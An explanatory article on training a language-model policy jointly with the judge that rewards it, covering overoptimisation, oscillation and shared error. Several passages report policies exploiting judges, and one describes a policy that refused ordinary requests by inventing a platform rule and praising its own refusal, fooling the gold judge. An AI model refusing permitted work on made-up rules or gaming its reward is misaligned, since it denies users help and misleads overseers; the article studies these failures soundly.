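# Training a policy together with the language-model judge that rewards it

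## What training a policy and its judge together means

Developers turn a raw language model into a useful one largely by scoring its answers. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the *policy*, answers a prompt. A program or another model scores the answer, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A program can score arithmetic, or code that has tests. For most other requests no such program exists, so a second language model, called the *judge*, scores the answers.

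In the simplest arrangement, developers train the judge once, freeze its weights and train the policy against it. Joint training, which papers also call co-evolution or co-adaptation, retrains the judge during the run on answers the policy has just produced, to keep the judge reliable on the answers it has to score. But because both models change at once and each affects the other's training, they can cycle without improving or settle on a mistake that neither corrects.

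### Policies and judges

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action in a given state. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition to text: the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the rule is the model's next-token probabilities. Every training step changes those probabilities, so answers drawn from the current policy, called *current samples* or on-policy samples, can look quite different from those the same model gave a thousand steps earlier.

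A *reward model* is a judge that reads a prompt and a whole answer and returns one number. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores an answer in pieces. If a ten-step derivation goes wrong at step six, a PRM can give the low score to that step instead of to the whole text. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, separate PRMs that score a step directly from those that write a critique of it first. Another group infers step scores without step labels, for instance from whether final answers are correct. A judge can also write a verdict on a complete answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges that reason about the answer in text and then give it a whole-number score from 0 to 9.

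### From preferences to a training step

Many reward models learn from comparisons, because a rater can more easily pick the better of two answers than give either one a consistent mark. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

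$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)}$$

The formula gives a probability of 50% for a gap of zero, 73% for a gap of one, and 95% for a gap of three. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only gaps, adding ten to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. The level of a score therefore has no meaning on its own, and reward models from different training runs may not share a scale. This causes problems if the judge changes partway through a run, but not if it stays fixed.

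The policy does not simply maximise the score. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the usual objective as reward minus a penalty for distance:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference's. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers the reference would rarely give. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

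One common way to maximise this objective needs only a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, and the judge gives two of them 1 and the other six 0. The group's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two good answers +1.73 each and the other six −0.58 each. The optimiser then raises the probability of every token in the good answers and lowers that of every token in the rest, in proportion to those figures. The mean serves as the *baseline*, so an answer is reinforced only if it scores above the mean. If all eight get the same score, the reward contributes nothing to the update. The judge therefore influences the policy only through score differences between current answers, so those differences have to be right.

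### Why a frozen judge fails

A frozen judge learned from answers that the policy no longer gives. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set this out as a case of distribution shift. Call the starting policy $\pi^1$. Raters compare pairs of its answers, and training looks for the judge parameters with the lowest loss $\mathcal{L}$ on such pairs; with unlimited labels it finds $\theta^\circ$. Some updates later the policy has become $\pi^i$, and the parameters one now wants are $\theta^*$, which have the lowest loss on pairs from $\pi^i$. By the definition of a minimum,

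$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*),$$

and typically the two sides match only before the policy has moved. Labelling more answers from $\pi^1$ does not close the gap.

The argument depends on the assumption that no setting of the judge's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Given unlimited labels, a judge flexible enough to match those preferences everywhere would show no gap. But real judges are trained on few labels. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the labelled answers are a minuscule fraction of the possible ones, and that many reward functions fit the labels perfectly while almost all of them misrepresent the underlying preferences. Policy training then favours the answers the judge scores highest, including those it scores too high. The result is *overoptimisation*, in which the judge's score keeps rising while quality by an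 outside measure falls.

Ackermann and colleagues show the mechanism in a toy problem where an "answer" is a point on a plane and the judge is a tiny neural network. The judge ranks the first policy's points well but becomes less accurate as the policy moves, and the true reward rises and then falls. Refitting the judge to the original labels, weighted towards points the current policy would produce, brings the policy close to the optimum in three stages. In a summarisation task, the same method raised the share of summaries preferred to a reference from 62.9% to 73.6% with no new labels. Refitting the judge accounts for only part of this gain. In a single-run ablation, moving the KL penalty's reference model forward raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5% with the old judge, and the full method reached 71.7%.

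*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides cleaner evidence that training the judge on fresh answers helps. A *gold judge*, a larger fixed model that stands in for human opinion, labelled the answers and graded the results. The policy's gold score dropped below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200 if the judge was fitted only to the starting model's answers. The score stayed positive with judges retrained over four rounds, even when each judge learned from the newest batch alone, so a bigger dataset cannot explain the difference.

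A process reward model can also become inaccurate as the policy changes, even if its scores were once perfect. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, train theirs to estimate the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from a partial solution. That probability depends on the policy, so the correct score for the same partial solution may change when the policy does.

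Training the judge on new answers helps more than training it longer on old ones. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), the judge generates the grading criteria. Further training on the current policy's answers brought larger gains than further training on the original policy's answers, which could make the judge worse.

### One round of joint training

A *round* is one pass through five steps.

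1. **Sample.** The current policy writes answers to a set of prompts.
2. **Label.** Some source marks the answers or picks the better of each pair. If the source is neither the policy nor the judge, for example a person or a program that checks the result, the mark is an *outside label*.
3. **Update the judge** on the new labels, with or without the old ones.
4. **Score.** The updated judge scores answers from the current policy.
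5. **Update the policy** towards the answers that scored well.

Rounds vary widely in length. Wolf and colleagues collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, trained a fresh reward model, ran 6,000 steps of policy training, and did this four times. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates the judge at every training iteration. The policy there is a model that writes critiques, and the judge scores them. The method updates the judge on one part of the data before using it on the rest, so that no score comes from an outdated judge. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) instead trains the policy first, against the existing judge, then updates the judge by comparing the policy's outputs, without new human labels.

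Labelling without people is cheap, but it removes the main outside source that could show when the judge and policy are wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that if the two adapt too closely to each other without outside grounding, they can end up relying on the same shortcuts.

### Tracking, oscillation, chasing and shared error

Three measurements describe the state of a loop. The judge's *score* is the average number it gives to current samples. Its *accuracy on current samples*, as Ackermann and colleagues define it, is the share of pairs of these samples that it ranks the same way as a trusted outside source; guessing gives 50%. *Outside quality* is how good the samples are by a measure independent of the judge, such as human preference or success on checkable problems.

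| Behaviour | Judge's score | Accuracy on current samples | Outside quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Usually climbs; may jump when the judge changes | Stays high, or dips briefly and recovers | Rises or holds |
| Oscillation | Swings back to earlier values | Swings as old weaknesses return | Rises and falls over the same range |
| Chasing | Climbs between judge updates, drops at each one | Falls as the policy trains, recovers at each update | Makes no lasting gain |
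| Shared error | High, steady or rising | Low by outside labels, though high by the loop's own | Stalls or falls |

Suppose a judge overrates long answers, and the policy learns to pad. Developers retrain the judge on padded answers, and it now marks length down. If the policy then turns terse, and a judge retrained only on terse answers favours length again, the pair is oscillating. If the policy instead replaces padding with flattery, then false confidence, then decorative formatting, and the judge corrects each habit after it appears, the pair is chasing. Oscillation and chasing can produce almost the same training curves, so somebody has to read the answers to see whether the old ones come back. Training looks steadier than in either case when the two models share an error. For example, both might accept a wrong formula, so that the policy uses it, the judge approves it, and each new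 batch of self-generated labels reinforces it.

### What the judge's score leaves out

Write $R^*(x,y)$ for the score a perfect judge would give, on the same scale. Then for a policy $\pi$

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]}_{\text{judge's score}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R^*(x,y)]}_{\text{quality}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)-R^*(x,y)]}_{\text{judge's error}}$$

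Policy training raises the judge's score, whether the increase comes from better responses or from errors in the judge that the policy exploits. Retraining the judge makes scores harder to interpret, since a drop may mean that the judge now detects an exploit or only that its scale has shifted.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, which kept the judges frozen, a high score from the training judge did not show whether a policy's gold score had improved. Most policies trained against judges that score without reasoning reached the training judge's maximum of 9 while their gold score collapsed. Policies trained against the full reasoning judges also came close to 9, but their gold score rose steeply.

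When the researchers read the answers, they found that one apparently successful policy was refusing requests, inventing a platform rule that forbade each one, and adding a note that praised the refusal. The gold judge rated these answers highly, and so did a different model on a public benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing. The gold judge had also labelled the training judges' data and supplied the reasoning they imitated, so it was poorly suited to detecting their errors.

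Testing the judge on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed the problem either. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, working from written grading criteria, scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement with the gold judge, yet the gold score of the policy it rewarded still collapsed. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored only 85.9, and its policy's gold score rose sharply. The test answers came from neither policy, so a judge's accuracy has to be measured on samples from the current policy.

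### The choices, in order

The designer must first decide whether to update the judge at all. This depends on how far training will move the policy from the reference model, because in a short run that stays close to it, the policy may never leave the region where a frozen judge is accurate. If the judge is updated, it needs labels for its new data, which can come from people, from a program that checks answers, or from the models in the training loop. The designer must also decide how much to train the policy between judge updates and which model to update first. The last decision is what to carry over from one round to the next, which Wolf and colleagues divide into the preference data, the earlier reward models and the policy's starting weights.

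The remaining choice is how to recognise trouble, and it is better made before the run begins. This means choosing at least one outside measure that is used in neither the judge's labels nor the policy's reward, and deciding how large a fall in that measure will stop the run.

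## A small model of stable, oscillating and self-confirming training

An example with one prompt and two possible answers is enough to reproduce tracking, oscillation and shared error. The example is invented for illustration, and its thresholds are not measurements of any real system. Readers can check every step by hand and see which change in the judge's training turns one behaviour into another.

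### The set-up

One answer is good and the other is bad. The policy gives the bad one with probability $p$. The arithmetic is simpler in log-odds, $x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is 50%, 1 when it is 73% and −1 when it is 27%. The judge scores the bad answer above the good one by a margin $e$, so a positive margin means that the judge ranks the pair wrongly. In each round the policy moves by

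$$x \leftarrow x + \eta e .$$

The step size $\eta$ includes everything that makes the policy move further per round. If the policy takes five updates against an unchanged judge instead of one, $\eta$ is five times as large. A weaker KL penalty also increases $\eta$, because maximising the judge's score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy shifts the log-odds by exactly $e/\beta$, which gives $\eta = 1/\beta$.

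With a frozen judge whose margin stays at +1 and a step size of 1, the share of bad answers rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and then 95% over three rounds. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar case, in which the judge passes or fails each answer with fixed error rates. The outcome depends on the chance that a good answer passes minus the chance that a bad one does. Bad answers take over if this difference is negative and die out if it is positive, in which case noise in the judge only slows the process. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose or fell with the sign of the difference, as predicted. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined real test suites that pass too many wrong programs but still favour right ones on average, and found that training did not amplify the wrong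 programs.

Rad and colleagues note that the error rates may drift when the policy and judge train together, in which case their formula gives only the direction of learning at that moment. Predicting where a joint run ends up also requires a rule for how the judge's margin responds to the policy.

### A judge refitted on the latest batch only

Suppose the judge overrates the bad answer by default and learns better only from examples. Bad answers in its batch teach it a margin of −1. Without them it falls back to +1. If developers refit the judge each round on the latest batch alone, the two effects mix in proportion to $p$:

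$$e = p\cdot(-1) + (1-p)\cdot(+1) = 1-2p .$$

The loop is in equilibrium only at $p = 1/2$, where the margin is zero. Near that point, $p \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{x}{4}$, so $e \approx -x/2$. The effect of a small disturbance depends on the step size and on which model is updated first.

If developers refit the judge first and then move the policy, each round multiplies the disturbance by a constant:

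$$x_{t+1} = \left(1-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\right)x_t .$$

The factor is positive for $\eta$ below 2, so the disturbance fades smoothly. Between 2 and 4 the factor is negative but its size is below one, so the policy overshoots to the other side each round by a shrinking amount. Above 4 the overshoot grows each round.

If both models update simultaneously, the policy responds to a margin that the judge learned from the previous batch. The extra round of delay gives

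$$x_{t+2} = x_{t+1} - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,x_t .$$

Substituting $x_t = \lambda^t$ gives $\lambda^2 - \lambda + \eta/2 = 0$, whose roots are $\lambda = \tfrac12\left(1 \pm \sqrt{1-2\eta}\right)$. For $\eta$ up to 0.5, the roots are real and lie between 0 and 1, so the loop settles smoothly. Above 0.5, the roots are complex and the loop oscillates. Each root then has squared magnitude $\eta/2$, so the oscillations shrink if $\eta$ is below 2 and grow if it is above 2.

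| Step size $\eta$ | Judge refitted first, then policy moves | Both update simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Settles smoothly | Settles smoothly |
| 0.5 to 2 | Settles smoothly | Spirals inwards |
| 2 to 4 | Flips from side to side, shrinking | Swings grow |
| Above 4 | Flips grow | Swings grow |

The two runs below, both with a step size of 3, show how much the order can matter. They use the full equations, not the approximation, and start with 73% bad answers and a judge already fitted to them.

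| Share of bad answers after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Simultaneous | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The swings do not grow forever, because the margin stays between −1 and +1. For example, with the judge first and $\eta = 5$, the policy ends up alternating between about 14% and 86% bad answers.

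Even the smoothest run converges to a policy that gives the bad answer half the time and a judge that can't distinguish it from the good one. Smaller steps and a better order stop the oscillation, but not the forgetting that caused it.

Other small models show a similar dependence on step size and update order. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same sequence, from smooth decay through shrinking flips to instability, for a policy tied to a moving average of its own past weights. The best-known example comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes samples and a discriminator scores how real they look. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces a GAN to one parameter for each model. The parameters move away from equilibrium at every learning rate if both models update simultaneously. With alternating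 updates, they circle without settling, and become unstable once the learning rate passes a threshold. Extra updates to either model count towards this threshold in the same way as a higher learning rate.

The GAN result is worse because the discriminator carries its old slope from one step to the next and nothing pulls that slope back to zero. Refitting from scratch discards the old margin, which damps the oscillation. Mescheder and colleagues restored convergence by penalizing the discriminator's gradient, which pulls the slope back toward zero. Updating the discriminator on a faster timescale did not help in their example, so training the judge more often will not always stop the cycling.

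*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) studies the delay in language-model self-play, where a Questioner earns reward for questions that a Solver answers correctly about half the time. In its toy model, the success rate depends on the gap between the Solver's ability and the question's difficulty. With ability at 0 and difficulty at 0.5, the Solver succeeds 38% of the time, so the Questioner shifts towards easier questions. If the Solver's ability meanwhile rises to 1, its success rate on the old questions is already 62%, and the Questioner should have shifted towards harder ones.

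The theorem proves that a single update can harm the next round's objective, but not that the loop cycles. Some evidence of cycling comes from Fan and colleagues, who reproduced a self-play method called R-Zero and tested successive Questioners on successive Solvers. The third Questioner's questions were harder, the fourth's were easier for every Solver, and the fifth's were harder again. The difficulty did reverse in an actual training run, but three versions are too few to establish a lasting cycle.

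### A judge that keeps what it has learned

Now change only what happens when bad answers become rare. The judge still learns from each batch in proportion to $p$, but it no longer falls back to its default:

$$e \leftarrow e - p\,(e+1).$$

Each round closes a fraction $p$ of the gap between the current margin and −1. The loop below starts from $p = 0.5$ and $e = 1$, with $\eta = 1$, and updates the judge first.

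| Round | Judge's margin $e$ | Share of bad answers $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.69 | 0.23 |
| 4 | −0.76 | 0.12 |
| 5 | −0.79 | 0.06 |
| 6 | −0.80 | 0.03 |

The bad answer dies out at any step size and in either update order. While the margin is positive, the share of bad answers can't fall, so the judge keeps receiving examples of them until the margin turns negative. After that, the margin can't rise again. A negative margin is enough for the policy to eliminate the bad answer, and once the policy stops producing it, the judge has no more examples to learn from. The margin therefore levels off near −0.81 and never reaches −1.

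Step size still determines how far the bad answer spreads before its share falls. Suppose the policy gives the bad answer only 1% of the time at first, as it might with an exploit it has barely discovered. With $\eta = 1$, the share climbs to 25% by the fifth round before falling. With $\eta = 3$, it reaches 58% in two rounds. The judge can't learn to reject an answer until the policy gives it fairly often, and a policy that changes quickly can adopt it widely in the meantime. A developer who sees an exploit spreading therefore can't yet tell whether the loop is failing or is about to correct itself.

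The small model assumes that the judge never forgets what it learned earlier in training, but every real judge forgets some of it. In practice, a judge retains what it learned mainly because its developers keep old data in its training set.

### A judge trained on the policy's majority answer

Both judges so far received correct labels. Suppose instead that the loop has no outside labels, and the judge learns to prefer whichever answer the policy gives more often:

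$$e = 2p-1 .$$

This is the first judge's rule with the sign reversed, which makes the balance point unstable at every step size. Near $p = 1/2$, each round multiplies the disturbance by $1+\eta/2$, which is always greater than one. If 55% of answers are bad at the start and $\eta = 1$, the share rises to 57%, 61%, 66%, 73%, 81% and 89% over six rounds and continues toward 100%. If 45% are bad at the start, the share of good answers rises through the same values. Whichever answer is more common at the start takes over, and the judge's agreement with the policy grows just as steadily in both runs.

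A few outside labels can reverse the outcome if they come early. Let a fraction $w$ of the judge's labels be correct labels from outside that teach a margin of −1, so that $e = (1-w)(2p-1) - w$. When 55% of answers are bad, the margin is negative if more than about 9% of the labels come from outside, and the bad answer then dies out. This threshold rises to 18% two rounds later, when 61% of answers are bad, and to 44% when 90% are bad.

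*Co-RL* (2026) reports similar behaviour in TTRL, a real training method that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote. As training went on, TTRL increasingly reinforced wrong majorities, and performance collapsed late in the run. Two different models that labelled each other's answers avoided the collapse and finished about 22 percentage points higher on a mathematics benchmark.

### What the model leaves out

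The small model's largest omission is that a real policy has many ways to exploit a judge. The small model has only one bad answer, so the judge has no series of new exploits to chase. If there were a hundred, even a judge that never forgets would have to see each exploit before it could reject it, and each might have its own rise to 25% or 58%. Perfect memory prevents old exploits from returning, but it prevents chasing only if the judge generalises from the exploits it has seen to those it has not, or if the policy runs out of new ones.

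The model also uses exact proportions, whereas real training uses samples. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 37% of batches of 100, so the judge may learn nothing about it for several rounds. Wrong labels would weaken the correction further, and when answers are almost evenly split under majority labelling, chance decides which one wins. Because the model has no sampling noise, it also can't show how update order affects the variance of the policy's gradient.

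Sampling also changes the policy's update. In Rad and colleagues' equation, learning slows as either answer becomes rare, because the optimiser has nothing to compare when all the answers in a group are identical. The simple rule $x \leftarrow x + \eta e$ does not slow down in this way, so a very rare answer would probably return more slowly in a real run than in this model. The thresholds of 0.5, 2 and 4 would also change, but longer delays and larger steps should still push a loop of this kind towards oscillation.

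Finally, prompts in the model can't influence one another. This matters most for majority labelling. The majority answer to a prompt never changes in the model, so label accuracy across a set of independent prompts would stay constant and the policy's accuracy would level off. But label accuracy fell in the TTRL run, so some majorities must have gone from right to wrong. That requires either sampling noise or a habit learned on one prompt spreading to others.

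### The same failures in coevolutionary algorithms

Researchers in evolutionary computation named most of these failures long before anyone trained language models together. A coevolutionary algorithm keeps two populations of candidate solutions, scores each candidate in contests against the other, and copies the winners with random changes. A candidate's score depends on its current opponents, much as a policy's reward depends on the current judge.

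*Cycling* is the counterpart of oscillation. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, trace it to contests in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Populations can then improve at every step and still return to earlier strategies. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved populations of rock–paper–scissors players that returned to the same strategies about every 40 generations. When a population favours paper, its opponents do better with scissors, which in turn gives rock the advantage.

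Such cycles are easy to miss because they don't show up in scores against current opponents. Researchers therefore replay the best candidates of each generation against earlier opponents and plot the results. Regular cycling should produce diagonal bands. Cartlidge and Bullock examined 22 published plots and found none with regular bands. Ten had an irregular tartan pattern, which could come from irregular cycling or from random drift. A language-model run could also oscillate irregularly.

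Researchers usually counter cycling by storing past opponents in an archive and testing new candidates against them, which resembles the judge that keeps its lessons. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compared three archive methods with one that kept a varied population and discarded changes that helped only against familiar opponents. In a simulated chase between predator and prey robots, all four produced lasting progress, and the method without an archive did best. Varied opponents, like memory, can therefore protect against cycling. Bader-Natal and Pollack's *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* lists forgetting as a failure separate from cycling, because a population can lose a skill and never regain it.

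*Disengagement* occurs when one population beats the other so completely that all members within each population get the same score, so selection can't favour any of them. Cartlidge and Bullock's *Caring versus Sharing* describes an experiment in which two populations competed to evolve strings with the most ones, and random mutation favoured one side. Once the populations disengaged, both drifted back towards the levels that mutation alone would produce. Similarly, when a judge gives every answer in a group the same mark, only the KL penalty acts on the policy, pulling it back towards the reference model. The two-answer model can't disengage, because its policy responds to the margin even when it almost never gives one of the answers.

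Cartlidge and Bullock reduced disengagement by giving the strongest candidates less credit for winning every contest. But opponents that are too mild also stop pushing the other side to improve, and Cartlidge and Bullock had no automatic way to set how much to reduce the credit.

A *mediocre stable state* is an equilibrium in which neither side gains by changing, although both could be much better. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) describe learning as a game between a teacher, who looks for weaknesses, and a student, who wants to avoid correction. If their rewards are too closely aligned, the teacher may settle for easy questions. Their example is a class where students get every answer right and give the teacher good evaluations for not asking anything harder. Two programs that learn by playing each other can collude similarly,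 by aiming for draws or taking turns to lose. Pollack and Blair suggest that backgammon avoids this because the dice keep forcing play into new positions.

Shared error is a stable but mediocre state based on a false belief. The refitted judge's resting point is also stable but mediocre, with half the answers bad, even though all its labels are correct.

Aligned selection can also make two components dependent on each other's quirks. In *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined agents that train together with a bank of written skills. The training methods tend to keep a change to the bank if it helps the current policy. The paper proves that no rewrite of the final bank drawn from the candidates already considered can improve the policy, which follows almost directly from choosing the best candidate. The experiments are stronger evidence. Rewording the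 skills without changing their meaning lowered one agent's success rate of 50.3% by 10.9 points, and sensitivity to changes in the bank grew during training in five of six settings.

Developers could select judge updates in the same way as skill banks, by keeping those under which the current policy scores well. In the theory of Feng and colleagues, the fragility decreases if selection instead favours skill banks that challenge the policy.

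## Deciding whether the judge should be updated

A frozen judge loses accuracy as the policy changes, but updating it takes labels and computing time and changes the reward that the policy is learning to maximize. The choice depends on how quickly the judge's accuracy falls and whether anyone can supply labels good enough to restore it.

### Four options and their costs

| Option | Cost | Main weakness |
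|---|---|---|
| Freeze an existing judge | No new labels or judge training | Accuracy falls as the policy moves away from the answers the judge learned from |
| Fit the judge once to the starting policy's answers, then freeze it | One batch of labels and one judge training run | The judge starts out more accurate but ages in the same way |
| Refit the judge every round | New labels and more judge training in each round | The reward changes abruptly between rounds, and an exploit can spread within one |
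| Update the judge at every step | Labels as fast as the policy produces answers, and two models in training at once | The reward never holds still, and a bad label takes effect before anyone can notice it |

Liu and colleagues report enough about their hardware to estimate roughly how much compute judge training takes. Their reasoning judges needed two or three passes of supervised training, at about 10 hours each on 8 GPUs, and then 20 to 40 hours of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs, for a total of 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours. A full policy run took roughly 7,700 GPU-hours (about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which served the judge). Training the judge once therefore added 10% to 20% to the compute for a run, not counting the labels. Training it from scratch in each of four rounds would add 40% to 80%, though continuing from the previous round's weights should take less.

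### Policies trained against frozen judges

The same study is the most detailed test of freezing the judge. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges, using the gold judge's scores on about 164,000 examples. The answers came from a general pool of models, so the judges did not learn from fresh samples of the policies they would later reward. Three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts during training.

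A larger non-reasoning judge delayed overoptimisation and let the policy reach a higher peak first, but no judge size prevented it, and neither did a KL penalty. A developer could take advantage of the delay by stopping training near the peak, but would need a measure independent of the judge to find it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose steeply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, once the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold score eventually fell, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

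Two variations help explain why reasoning made a difference. When Liu and colleagues did not first train a reasoning judge to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge fell only from 85.9 to 85.1, yet policies trained with it overoptimised much as they did with non-reasoning judges. Shortening the reasoning from an average of 982 tokens to 43 also made overoptimisation worse. The experiments are consistent with imitation either making the judges more discerning or giving them the gold judge's blind spots.

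Liu and colleagues did not update any judge during policy training, so they can't show that updates would have helped. Fresh labels from the gold judge could have corrected the non-reasoning judges, because it recognised the bad answers that fooled them. But it gave high marks to the answers that fooled the reasoning judges, so retraining those judges on its labels would have taught them to approve the exploit. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the exploit, but it still missed it.

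### Fitting the judge once

A judge that won't be updated during the run can at least be trained beforehand on answers from the policy it will reward. In *RLLM*, a method that also forms part of *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and gpt-oss-120b marked each answer right or wrong. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on a balanced set of 18,774 of these examples, then kept it frozen while the policy trained on 3,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained two more judges in the same way on answers from other models.

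| Judge, 32 billion parameters | Policy's average accuracy on five mathematics contests |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.2% |
| Prompted, with no judge training | 41.9% |
| Trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% |
| Trained on answers from Qwen3-8B | 40.4% |
| Trained on the policy's own starting answers | 43.4% |

The two judges trained on other models' answers did slightly worse than the judge with no training, even though both became more accurate on answers like the ones they had learned from. Training on the policy's own answers gave a modest advantage, which came from three of the five contests. On the other two, the judges trained on other models' answers were marginally ahead.

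Fitting also requires a judge that can learn the task. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on held-out answers from 70.3% to 81.1%, but raised the accuracy of a judge as small as the policy only from 56.6% to 56.9%. The policy rewarded by the small judge finished at 37.8%, compared with 38.8% when that judge was left untrained.

The reward model can also be fitted to the policy's answers after the policy has trained. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024), the policy first trains against an ordinary reward model. The reward model then retrains on the trained policy's answers, and the policy trains again against the new version. This has an advantage over sampling the starting policy, because the later answers can include exploits that emerged during training. However, the method uses no new human labels, so the new reward model is less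 likely to detect an exploit that the old one rewarded.

### The case for a fixed reward

With a frozen judge, the policy has one objective for the whole run, and its scores stay comparable throughout. This also makes experiments easier to interpret. If a developer changes the learning rate and the policy improves, a change in the judge can't be the reason.

*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a frozen judge partly for these reasons. The paper trains chemistry language models to give consistent answers in both directions. For example, the policy predicts the product of a reaction from its ingredients. A frozen copy of the same model then reads the predicted product, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the original ingredients. Freezing the copy saved computation, kept the reward stable and let the researchers isolate the effect of round-trip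 consistency. One model's exact-match accuracy at predicting reactions rose from 55.9% to 60.1% without labelled answers.

A judge that is frozen within a round can still be replaced between rounds. In Kong and colleagues' iterative version, the two directions swap roles, and a frozen copy of the improved model becomes the next judge. Accuracy kept improving in both directions over four iterations on reaction data. They did not try a judge that changes while the policy trains, so they have evidence that freezing works, but not that it works better.

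An answer's reward can change even when the judge's weights do not. If the judge ranks each answer against the policy's other answers, the same answer may win most comparisons early in training and lose most of them later. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each answer with a small set of reference answers from a fixed policy and counting how many it beats. With an 8-billion-parameter judge and a policy that reasons before answering, fixed references scored 39.4% on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, against 38.7% for ranking the policy's answers against each other. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, fixed references scored slightly lower, at 35.8% against 36.4%. The choice of method therefore made little difference on this benchmark. Fixed references also have a limit, since a policy that beats all of them gets the same reward for every answer.

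### Two cases where changing the reward hurt

Stronger warnings about changing a reward mid-run come from outside text generation. In *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, Li (2026) trained an agent to divide a simulated satellite's bandwidth among 19 beams. The reward combined five terms, including data rate, outages and a penalty for switching, and a separate program could adjust their weights when the traffic pattern changed. On unfamiliar patterns, nearly constant weights gave a throughput of 342.1 megabits per second, while weights tuned to each pattern gave 103.3 (standard deviation 96.8 across eight runs). When a fine-tuned language model set the weights, the weight it gave outages jumped between about 0.005 and 0.50, and throughput fell to 45.3 (standard deviation 43.0).

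Li blames the agent's *critic*, a second network that predicts future reward and supplies the baseline for each update. Every change of weights makes the critic's predictions wrong, so it must relearn them. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The constant and tuned weights differed in their values as well as their steadiness, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Limiting the program to one gradual change per 1,000 steps should have helped, but throughput was 34.7, compared with 82.6 when changes were unrestricted. On familiar traffic patterns, a small network that changed the weights five times reached 357.9 and fixed weights reached 330.7, a difference within the noise between runs.

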